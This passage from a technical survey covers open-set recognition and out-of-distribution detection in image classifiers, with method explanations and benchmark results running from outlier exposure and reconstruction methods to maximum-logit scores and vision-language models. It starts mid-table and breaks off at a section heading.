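| Objectosphere loss | 96.6% | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| Objectosphere, score times length | no gain | 43.3% | 54.5% |

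The network with a background class is the fairest baseline because it trained on the same known unknowns. The new losses improved on it greatly for handwritten characters but by less than two points for the other CIFAR-100 classes, where multiplying by length made more difference. On house numbers, the entropic loss did worse than plain softmax at all four reported false acceptance rates.

The length penalty has also helped outside image recognition. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) applied both losses to identifying 20 amino acids from the light they scatter. The Objectosphere loss produced 89% fewer inconclusive results than the entropic loss.

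### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained on much larger and more varied collections of known unknowns, which they called outliers. Their method minimises

(average loss on known inputs) + λ × (average outlier loss).

For a softmax classifier, the outlier loss is the cross-entropy between the softmax scores and a uniform distribution. The entropic open-set loss uses the same formula for known unknowns, so the two methods differ mainly in their training data.

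For the CIFAR classifiers, the researchers took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, after removing every image that also appeared in CIFAR. They trained each classifier normally, then for ten more passes with the outliers at λ = 0.5, and used the largest softmax score for detection. The extra training reduced accuracy only slightly. One CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, and a network trained with outliers from the beginning had an error rate of 4.26%.

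Detection improved greatly on average, but the results behind each average varied widely. Each average covers eight sets of unknown inputs, including artificial noise and blobs. Places365 contains scene photographs in 365 categories, and Places69 contains scenes from 69 other categories.

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of eight sets | 0.893 | 0.978 |
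| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 | average of eight sets | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| Places365 | average of eight sets | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Places365 | Places69 | 0.615 | 0.631 |

Outlier exposure barely helped when the unknown classes closely resembled the known ones, as with CIFAR-10 for a CIFAR-100 classifier or new scenes for a scene classifier. The one exception was a classifier trained on the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, which improved from 0.728 to 0.979 on other ImageNet classes. Its outliers came from a larger version of ImageNet that excluded the test classes, so they resembled the test unknowns unusually closely. Cropping may also explain part of the difference, since all the TinyImageNet images were cropped around their objects but some test images could not be.

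### How far background data transfers

No background sample can represent every unknown class, so its value depends on how well the training transfers to classes outside the sample. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier with letters as background examples helped it reject CIFAR photographs, but training it with CIFAR photographs did not help it reject letters. Photographs look so different from handwritten digits that a network can reject them without learning what distinguishes a digit from another written character.

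Hendrycks and colleagues had more success with photographs as outliers. A house-number classifier trained this way became better at detecting letters and emojis. Their web collection was far more diverse than CIFAR and probably included some lettering, and the house-number images were also photographs, so the two results are compatible. They also found that outliers work better when they are closer to the known data. In their text experiments, raw outlier sentences contained superficial cues that made them too easy for a network to identify, and removing low-quality sentences improved the detectors.

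The diversity of the outliers mattered more than the number of images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common unknown inputs are. It was 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using known images with added noise as outliers did not improve detection of other unknown inputs, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest unknown inputs but slightly worsened detection of noise.

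### Generated unknowns

If suitable background data is unavailable, a generative model can produce images to use in its place. Early methods used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to turn random numbers into images and a discriminator to distinguish these images from real ones.

Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017), in *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, generated mixtures of known classes. Their method, G-OpenMax, has four steps.

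1. Train a GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as random numbers. With three classes, the label for the first is (1, 0, 0).
2. Give the generator mixed labels, such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), to produce images between the known classes.
3. Classify these images with an ordinary network trained on the known classes. Keep an image if the network's answer differs from the class with the largest weight in the mixture.
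4. Train a new network with the selected images as an extra class, then apply OpenMax to its outputs.

The method assumes that unknown classes share features with the known ones, as handwritten characters do with one another. Ge and colleagues explicitly exclude objects from other datasets. A generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced some images resembling 8s and 9s. The method improved on OpenMax for digits and for a larger set of handwritten symbols, but on the larger set the generator did not converge reliably with 60 classes, so the researchers trained it on random groups of 20.

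Ge and colleagues found no obvious improvement on natural photographs. The generator either blended classes into unrealistic objects or produced images that looked like a single class. A blend of two digits often still looks like a character, but there may be no plausible object halfway between two unrelated ImageNet classes.

#### Counterfactual images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image and change it until a classifier no longer recognises it. An encoder E turns the image x into a vector E(x), and a generator G turns vectors back into images. The method searches for the vector z that minimises

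‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ exp(C_i(G(z)))),

where C_i is the logit that an ordinary classifier gives to class i. The first term keeps the new image similar to the original. The second is the loss for assigning the image to an unknown class with a fixed logit of zero, and it falls as the logits of the known classes fall. For logits of 8, 5 and 1, the second term is about 8.05. If the search lowers all three to −3, it falls to 0.14, and the unknown class then has a probability of 87%.

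Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 of these images and added them to the training set as one extra class. At test time, they subtracted the largest known-class probability from the probability of the extra class and rejected the input if the result was high. For comparison, they built a version of G-OpenMax with their own generator. The original AUROC figures were as follows.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
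|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| OpenMax | 0.894 | 0.695 | 0.796 | 0.576 |
| G-OpenMax variant | 0.896 | 0.675 | 0.819 | 0.580 |
| Counterfactual images | 0.910 | 0.699 | 0.827 | 0.586 |

Counterfactual images gave the best result on every dataset, but the gains were small. On CIFAR-10, the improvement over softmax was 0.022, less than the standard deviation of 0.038 across five random selections of known classes. The method also raised accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes from 80.1% to 82.1%. The new classifier started from the old one's weights, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional training.

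A basic limitation of this search is that it uses the old classifier to decide what counts as unknown. If that classifier confidently labels owls as T-shirts, images of owls do not meet the condition for unknown images, so the search does not favor producing them.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared real outliers with images from another GAN-based method, by Lee and others. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the generated images raised average AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and further training on real outliers raised it to 0.972. For CIFAR-100, the three figures were 0.672, 0.693 and 0.779. These results suggest that a varied collection of real images is the better choice when one is available.

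### Reconstruction under each known label

*Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021), by Yue and colleagues, argues that nobody can generate examples of an unlimited number of unknown classes, so its method generates only versions of the input that belong to known classes. According to *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023), the method produces one version of a test image for each known label and rejects the image if even the closest version is too different from it.

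Oza and Patel (2019) had already used a similar test in *C2AE*. In their autoencoder, an encoder turns an image into features, and a decoder, which also receives a class label, reconstructs the image from those features.

1. Train the encoder and a classifier on the known classes in the ordinary way, then stop updating both.
2. Train the decoder to reproduce an image when it receives the correct label, and to output an image from another class when it receives a wrong one.
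3. For a new image, take the classifier's predicted label and run the decoder once for every known label. Reject the image if the smallest reconstruction error is above a threshold.

The decoder's loss is

α‖X − X̃_m‖₁ + (1 − α)‖X′ − X̃_n‖₁,

averaged over the training images. X is the original image, X̃_m its reconstruction with the matching label, X′ an image from another class and X̃_n the output with a wrong label. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Oza and Patel set α to 0.9, so accurate reconstruction had nine times the weight of the wrong-label task.

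For example, a picture of a shirt might have errors of 12 with the label "shirt", 40 with "coat" and 55 with "shoe". With a threshold of 20, the system accepts the picture because its error with "shirt" is below the threshold. A picture of an owl should have large errors with all three labels.

To set the threshold, Oza and Patel fit extreme value curves to the largest errors with correct labels and the smallest errors with wrong ones. They choose the threshold with the lowest expected error for an assumed share of unknown inputs. In their face recognition tests, they set this share to half the openness, which requires knowing the number of unknown classes. A fixed share of one half worked almost as well.

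C2AE had an AUROC of 0.895 on CIFAR-10 and 0.748 on TinyImageNet, much higher than the 0.699 and 0.586 for counterfactual images. Oza and Patel took the figures for other methods from Neal and colleagues, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. C2AE is slow with many classes because it runs its decoder once per known class for each image.

### Why a good reconstruction does not prove that a class is known

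All photographs contain edges, textures and smooth areas, so a decoder that has learned to reproduce these in pictures of clothing may also reproduce an owl. C2AE's training with wrong labels is meant to prevent this. In the face recognition tests, a decoder trained only with correct labels got much worse as Oza and Patel added more unknown people, while one trained with both kinds of label was relatively stable. The version trained only with correct labels also used a cruder threshold, which may explain some of the difference.

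However, every wrong-label example in training comes from a known class. The decoder trains on the features of a shirt paired with the label "coat", but never on those of an owl. If the encoder gives an owl features similar to those of a T-shirt, the decoder may treat "T-shirt" as a matching label and reconstruct the owl well enough for the system to accept it.

The error also depends on how complicated the image is. A plain unknown object on a blank background may have a smaller error than a known object in a cluttered scene. Density models can fail in a similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a neural network that estimates the probability of an image, on CIFAR-10. It usually assigned higher probabilities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images, giving an AUROC of 0.158, far below chance. Outlier exposure raised this to 0.758.

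C2AE can also mislabel an input from a known class. Suppose the classifier labels a coat as a shirt, but the decoder reconstructs the image accurately when given the label "coat". The system accepts the image because the smallest reconstruction error across the labels is low, but it returns the classifier's wrong label. *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), which applied the method to recordings of places such as offices and metro stations, instead checks the reconstruction error under the predicted label. With this check, the system would wrongly reject the coat as unknown instead of calling it a shirt.

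### Using the reconstruction features in CROSR

*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018), by Yoshihashi and colleagues, uses reconstruction to preserve information that a classifier might discard. Their method, CROSR, trains one network to produce a classification output y and a second vector z that stores details needed to rebuild the image. The loss is the sum of the classification error and the squared reconstruction error.

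The classifier uses only y, but the detector uses y and z together. According to *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020), CROSR measures the distance from the combined vector to each class mean and fits a Weibull distribution to these distances. It thus resembles OpenMax with additional features, and its test-time score does not include the reconstruction error.

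Suppose an owl's y is 1 unit from the mean for T-shirts and its z is 4 units away. The combined distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. If almost all T-shirts are within 2 units of the mean by this measure, the detector can reject the owl even though its y alone is typical of a T-shirt. But z must also record lighting, pose and background, because the decoder needs them to rebuild the image. An ordinary T-shirt photographed in an unusual setting could therefore be as far from the mean as the owl.

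Like OpenMax, CROSR uses one mean per class, so it also has trouble with classes that form several groups. The Gaussian mixture method addresses this by modelling subclusters within each class.

### Prototypes and reciprocal points

A prototype is a learned point in the feature space that represents a typical member of a class, so an input close to it is more likely to belong to that class. *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020) uses reciprocal points instead. The reciprocal point for "shirt" represents everything that is not a shirt, so an input far from it is more likely to be a shirt.

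*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, extends the idea into a method called ARPL. For a feature vector F with m numbers and the reciprocal point P_k of class k, it defines the distance

d_k = ‖F − P_k‖²/m − F·P_k.

The first term is larger when F is far from P_k, and the second adds to the distance when the two vectors point in opposite directions. Suppose F = (3, 0), P₁ = (−1, 0) and P₂ = (1, 0). Then d₁ is 16/2 + 3 = 11 and d₂ is 4/2 − 3 = −1, so the system predicts the first class. It rejects an input if its largest distance is too small.

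During training, a softmax function converts the distances into class scores for the ordinary classification loss. A second term penalises a known input if its squared distance from its own class's reciprocal point, divided by m, exceeds a learned limit R. In the example, the squared distance divided by m is 8, so an R of 6 gives a penalty of 2 before weighting. The classification loss pushes known inputs away from their reciprocal points, and the penalty keeps them from moving too far. Unknown inputs should then fall closer to the reciprocal points, in the space between the known classes.

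The limit applies only to known inputs during training and does not restrict what the system accepts later. An input with a very long feature vector is far from every reciprocal point, so a threshold on the largest distance accepts it. ARPL therefore lacks the bound on open space that compact abating probability models provide.

ARPL can also generate "confusing samples" with a GAN. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as known data but that have similar scores across all known classes. The classifier is then trained to keep those scores similar. These images may fill gaps between the known classes, but the generator still learns only from known data, as in the earlier GAN methods.

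ARPL's classification rule is closer to that of an ordinary network than its geometry suggests. Expanding the distance gives

d_k = ‖F‖²/m − (1 + 2/m) F·P_k + ‖P_k‖²/m.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax, leaving a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as in the logits of an ordinary final layer. ARPL's distinctive effects must therefore come from the limit R, the generated samples, the restricted form of the constant, or the use of the full distance as a detection score. This makes it less surprising that Vaze and colleagues later matched ARPL with a carefully tuned ordinary classifier.

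## Detecting unknown classes with an ordinary trained classifier

A network trained only to classify the known classes produces several numbers that can serve as detection scores. Computing them requires no background data, generated images or changes to the training, so they are the obvious baseline for more elaborate methods. Vaze and colleagues found that this baseline had looked weak largely because earlier researchers had trained the network too briefly.

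### Five scores from one network

Let z_k be the logit of class k, p_k its softmax score, and F the feature vector from which the final layer computes the logits.

| Score | Formula | Familiar inputs have |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max p_k | high values |
| Maximum logit | max z_k | high values |
| Energy score | log Σ exp(z_k) | high values |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min (F − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (F − μ_k) | low values |
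| Nearest-neighbour distance | min ‖F − F_i‖ | low values |

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline in 2017. The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator.

Lee and others introduced the Mahalanobis distance as a detection score in 2018. It measures how far an input's feature vector is from the mean feature vector of a class, relative to how much the features vary within a class. A covariance matrix shared by all classes describes this variation. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, but an input 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16.

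The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from an input's feature vector to the closest stored feature vector F_i among all the training examples. *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision* (2019) applies it to a network trained to place examples of the same class close together, so an input with no close neighbours probably belongs to an unknown class.

#### Softmax and the maximum logit

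Logits of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) both give a maximum softmax probability of 0.987, because the differences between the logits are the same. The maximum logits are 10 and 5, and the energy scores are 10.01 and 5.01.

The energy score always exceeds the maximum logit by −log(max p_k), so the two differ most when several classes have high logits. The energy score is 6.00 for logits of (6, 0, 0) and 6.60 for (5.5, 5.5, 5.5), so the second input seems more familiar even though its three classes are tied.

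Trained networks seldom produce pairs of logit vectors like (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0), which sum to 20 and 5. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) observe in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that small starting weights and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, make each feature's weights sum to almost zero across the classes. As a result, the logits have nearly the same sum for every input.

In such a network, the maximum logit measures the top class's average lead over all the classes, while the maximum softmax probability depends mainly on its lead over the second-highest class. Suppose a five-class clothing network gives logits of (6, 6, −4, −4, −4) to a shoe halfway between a sneaker and an ankle boot, and (2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) to an owl. The maximum softmax probability is 0.50 for the shoe and 0.75 for the owl, so a softmax threshold would reject the shoe first. The maximum logits are 6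 and 2, so a threshold on the maximum logit would correctly reject the owl first.

If S is invertible, the distance scores accept only a bounded region of the feature space. But lengthening a feature vector can raise the largest logit indefinitely, so the maximum logit, like softmax confidence in ReLU networks, can accept inputs arbitrarily far from the data.

### Accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones

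Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at detecting unknown ones, although fitting the known classes more closely might be expected to make detection worse. They trained three methods on the standard small-image benchmarks, using five different divisions of each benchmark into known and unknown classes: an ordinary classifier with the maximum softmax probability, ARPL, and ARPL with GAN-generated samples. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

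That figure combines benchmarks that differ widely in difficulty. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from unknown digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so the differences between datasets alone would produce some correlation. A better test is to improve one kind of classifier on one dataset, which Vaze and colleagues did on TinyImageNet, using the maximum logit as the score.

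| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| The same, with stronger random changes to the images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| The same, with a gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5% | 0.784 |
| The same, with label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 0.840 |

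Across these experiments the correlation was 0.93, but the ratio between the gains in accuracy and AUROC varied too widely for accuracy alone to explain. Going from 100 to 200 passes raised accuracy by 13.4 points and AUROC by 0.052. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class, raised accuracy by only 1.7 points but AUROC by 0.046.

In a larger test, Vaze and colleagues used networks from several families that classify the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They tested them on the close and distant sets of unknown classes from their openness experiment, which they call hard and easy. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Within the ResNet family, whose members share a basic design, the correlations were 0.99 on the hard set and 1.00 on the easy set.

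One model, a vision transformer (ViT), departed from the trend on both sets. Before its final training on the 1,000 known classes, it had trained on a larger version of ImageNet that included the supposedly unseen categories. Those categories were therefore not strictly unknown to it, so the result cannot show whether the ViT design itself is better at detecting unknown classes.

### What better training did to the baseline

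The softmax figures in many earlier comparisons came from Neal and colleagues' 2018 experiments, in which every network trained for only 30 passes through the data. Training for 100 passes raised the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.577 to 0.689 with the same softmax score. Vaze and colleagues then applied their full training recipe to the baseline and to two specialised methods, choosing settings by accuracy on known classes alone.

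| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, 2018 figures | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Softmax, better training | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.965 | 0.830 |
| Counterfactual images, better training | 0.899 | 0.872 | 0.903 | 0.626 |
| ARPL with generated samples, published figures | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
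| ARPL with generated samples, better training | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.967 | 0.825 |

The maximum logit beat the best published results on four of the six benchmarks: house numbers, CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet. OpenHybrid, which adds a density model to the classifier's features, still had the best result on CIFAR-10, at 0.950. Vaze and colleagues could not match OpenHybrid's published performance with their own training, which used a tenth as many passes and much smaller batches.

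Better training also helped ARPL. With it, ARPL scored higher than the maximum logit on three benchmarks and lower on three, and their average AUROCs differed by 0.0003. The method based on counterfactual images improved on CIFAR-10 but was now well behind softmax. Its generator did not receive the improved training, so this comparison covers only its final classifier.

With the TinyImageNet network trained for 100 passes, the maximum logit had the higher AUROC, but softmax had the higher area under the OSCR curve, 0.514 against 0.507. One possible reason is that some known inputs have equally high logits for two classes. A shoe like this would be correctly accepted as known under the maximum logit, but the classifier may then give it the wrong label, and OSCR counts only known inputs that are labeled correctly.

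### Whether calibration explains the correlation

Vaze and colleagues suggest an explanation based on calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its accuracy at every confidence level equals that confidence. For example, it correctly classifies 80% of the known inputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. With unlimited data, minimising the usual classification loss produces perfect calibration. Vaze and colleagues therefore suspect that classifiers with fewer test errors are better calibrated, and that low confidence from these classifiers is a more reliable sign of an unknown class.

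Good calibration does not ensure that a classifier can detect unknown classes, because calibration concerns only inputs from known classes. A clothing classifier can be perfectly calibrated on clothes and still give every image of an owl a confidence of 0.99. Calibration also does not require confidence to vary between inputs. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC for detecting any unknown class is 0.5.

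Calibration also cannot explain the results for the maximum logit. Dividing every logit by the same positive constant can make a classifier much better or worse calibrated, but it does not change the order of the maximum logits, so their AUROC stays the same.

Improving a classifier's performance on the known classes cannot by itself guarantee that it will detect unknown ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better than chance performance without assumptions about which unknown distributions matter. The correlation between performance on known classes and detection of unknown ones has therefore been observed for particular networks and unknown classes, and it could fail for others.

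When a more accurate classifier has a higher AUROC, part of the gain may come from misclassifying fewer known inputs. Suppose a correctly classified known input scores above a random unknown input 90% of the time, and a misclassified one only 50% of the time. At 65% accuracy the AUROC is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.76, and at 85% accuracy it is 0.84, even though the scores of unknown inputs haven't changed.

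Vaze and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the features. For an example of class c, the classification loss is

−z_c + log Σ exp(z_k).

Once the network classifies an example correctly, a longer feature vector usually lowers this loss because it widens the gaps between the logits. A misclassified or uncertain example can have a lower loss with a shorter vector. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, the feature vectors of test images from known classes grew much longer during training than those of images from unknown classes, and vector length alone worked well as a detection score. This account fits the results better than calibration does because it includes a measurement on the unknown images.

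### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer propose an explanation for why unknown inputs have shorter vectors. Their familiarity hypothesis is that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained on clothing may have learned features that respond to collars, sleeves and laces. An owl activates few of them, so every logit stays low, and the owl can be detected as unknown even if no feature responds to its beak.

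In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about 10 features above a value of 1, and images from the other four classes activated about 6. To check that the missing features described objects and not backgrounds, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs from PASCAL VOC, which marks the outline of each object. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds and trains, and kept seven others, including cats and buses, as unknown classes. They also added ImageNet photographs of matching classes to the training set.

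1. They blurred the object in each known image and left the background sharp.
2. They recorded how each feature changed. If blurring lowered a feature's value on average for a class, they called it a presence feature for that class, and if blurring raised the value, an absence feature.
3. For each unknown image, they calculated how much each feature lowered the largest logit compared with its average contribution in known images of the predicted class.

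In the unknown image with the smallest maximum logit, presence features with positive weights lowered that logit by 6.23. Absence features with negative weights lowered it by another 1.11, and the other two combinations of feature type and weight sign lowered it by a total of 0.18. Across all 857 unknown images, presence features with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

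For the maximum logit, the hypothesis is partly true by construction. The final layer can only add up features that the network has learned, and training on clothes does not teach it to detect beaks. An unknown object could still lower a logit by activating features with negative weights, but the experiment's main result is that this hardly happened. The blurring left each object's outline intact, so the experiment did not measure the effect of features that respond only to outlines.

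#### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit would outperform the Mahalanobis distance, because the maximum logit counts only the features that matter for each class, while the Mahalanobis distance weights features the same way for every class. They compared AUROCs on small-image datasets and on Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet sets.

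| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

They also predicted that hiding a known object would make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects in the PASCAL images reduced AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.

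They also predicted that extra training classes would help by producing more informative features. They used ten CIFAR-100 classes as known classes and ten as unknown, then added the other 80 to training as separately labelled known unknowns. They still took the maximum logit over only the ten known classes, and AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

All three results agree with the hypothesis, but other explanations fit them too. Any score that depends on recognising the object should work less well when the object is blurred. The 80 extra classes came from the same collection as the unknown ones, so the network may have learned features from them that happened to suit those unknowns.

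### Failures that the hypothesis predicts

If a detector detects only the absence of familiar features, it should classify a photograph of an owl perched on a T-shirt as known. The T-shirt activates all its usual features, so its logit is high and the detector misses the owl. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one. They also predict that an attacker could easily hide an unknown object by altering the image to raise a single logit.

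A similar failure occurs without an attacker when an unknown class closely resembles a known one. Classifiers tend to mistake the unknown class for the known one with high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". For example, a classifier may mistake a new species of gull for a known one because the two share nearly all their features.

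Some researchers have therefore tried to detect unfamiliar features as well. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) treats the parts of an observation that familiar features don't explain as possible signs of novelty, and reports that this method misses fewer anomalies.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, look for such information in features that the network computes but hardly uses. A feature with a value of 5 and a weight of 0.01 adds only 0.05 to the logit, so even an unusually high value barely affects the maximum logit. Their score combines the original features with the same features multiplied by the class weights. Removing either part made detection worse, and Rabinowitz and colleagues report significantly better results than earlier methods across several network designs. Their approach can recover information that the final layer suppresses, but only if the earlier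 layers extracted it.

### The "wrong questions" critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no such adjustment can fix the basic problem. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit scores measure the network's uncertainty about which known label applies, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

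In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning features that separate cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

To estimate how well the features of ImageNet-trained networks can separate known from unknown classes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate them. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, but this holds only for linear classifiers, since a more flexible one might separate some of the overlapping examples.

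Another part of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the particular unknown class. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the unknown classes, and for one network, directions that helped detect one set of unknown classes made others harder to detect.

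Logit scores were unreliable for both known and unknown images. The networks were uncertain about photographs from the known data that contained several known objects, and the AUROC for separating these photographs from unknown classes was only about 0.6. The networks were as confident about images of striped textures, an unknown class, as they were about known images. With a ResNet-50 and a threshold that kept 95% of known images, the maximum softmax probability accepted 77% of images from one set of unknown ImageNet classes, and the maximum logit accepted 80%.

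Li and colleagues found similar limits in the usual remedies:

- Adding distance and logit scores together helped with some models and datasets but gave no consistent improvement.
- Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure doubt about the network's parameters. This doubt shrinks as known training data accumulate, even though unknown classes remain just as possible.
- Outlier exposure improved the detection of most unknown classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose images differed in style or quality from the training set.

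The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class has a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured matrix with one that weights every direction equally, the model fitted the known data less well but detected unknown classes better.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) presents its findings as complementary to the critique, and this result as independent support for its finding that rescaling features by their measured variation can harm detection. It also reports that the "unknown" set in one widely used benchmark included a class on which the model had trained. Excluding that class raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some apparent failures of detectors may therefore be errors in the test, although this does not affect Li and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs.

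These scores have no general guarantee, as both the critique and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues show. They can still be useful, because a score that measures something other than novelty can correlate with novelty, as the AUROCs above 0.9 on several benchmarks show. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but such an estimate requires an assumption about the unknown inputs.

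### Whether accuracy still predicts detection

Li and colleagues also compared accuracy with AUROC, computed from the maximum softmax probability, for 54 ImageNet models. The relationship was close to linear for weak and average models. Above about 75% accuracy, models with similar accuracy varied more in AUROC, and pretraining data mattered more. Models pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet had much higher AUROC but almost the same accuracy. The unknown test classes came from that larger version, so these models have the same problem as Vaze and colleagues' ViT. Vaze and colleagues had also noticed that the trend on small images became less clear at very high accuracy.

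The choice of score can change how well a classifier detects unknown classes, even when its accuracy stays fixed. In *Beyond the Simplex*, Sharma and Mourya (2026) trained each network once and then applied up to eleven scores to it, using small photographs and medical images. They focused on the distance to the nearest class prototype divided by the average distance to the others. They proved that this score accepts only a bounded region of feature space, but it usually did worse than nearest-neighbour and logit scores, so bounding the region was evidently not enough for good detection.

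Accuracy is an even less precise guide to detection among fine-grained classes, such as species of bird. In Vaze and colleagues' test on birds, an ordinary classifier with the maximum logit and a version of ARPL had almost the same accuracy, 86.2% and 85.9%. But the ordinary classifier had the higher AUROC, 0.883 against 0.835 for unknown species that differed clearly from the known ones, and 0.793 against 0.755 for more similar species. The similarity of the unknown species had a larger effect than the choice of method, lowering the ordinary classifier's AUROC by 0.09.

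*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the features directly for fine-grained classes. It builds on methods that place feature vectors on a sphere, with each class in a compact cluster. These methods use label smoothing, which changes the target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/C and the target for every other class from 0 to ε/C, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. *SmoothOperator* sets ε separately for each training example, using a larger value the more clearly the example already stands out from the nearest competing class.

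On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes several fine-grained datasets, this generally improved on the original methods, with gains of up to 4.7% in accuracy, AUROC and OSCR. Accuracy and detection improved together, which is consistent with the correlation Vaze and colleagues found. But the higher accuracy may not have caused the better detection, because tighter and more widely separated clusters could improve both.

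## Unknown classes for models pretrained on very large data

Many current systems start from a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, according to *TagFog* (2024). This training has no list of classes, so it is no longer obvious what "never seen in training" means.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

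A class can be absent from pretraining, from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task), or from the list of names the model must choose from.

| Absent from | Example | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No web image or caption shows or mentions an owl | Only someone who can search the whole collection |
| Fine-tuning | The fine-tuning images show only shirts and shoes | Whoever fine-tuned the model |
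| The list of names | The user offers "T-shirt", "coat" and "shoe" | Anyone who uses the model |

A class absent from fine-tuning may still be one that the system should recognise. If developers fine-tune a model on shirts and shoes but also list "coat" as a known class, the model should label a coat "coat", even though the fine-tuning data had no labelled coats. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* separates two tests of this ability. One covers all the listed classes, including those used for fine-tuning. In the other, none of the known classes were used for fine-tuning.

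*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) defines a class as unknown if its name is not in the list of class names given to the model. An owl is unknown if "owl" is not on the list, even if the pretraining data contained many owls. This definition is easy to apply, but it makes the same photograph known or unknown depending on which names the user typed.

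### How a list of prompts closes the set

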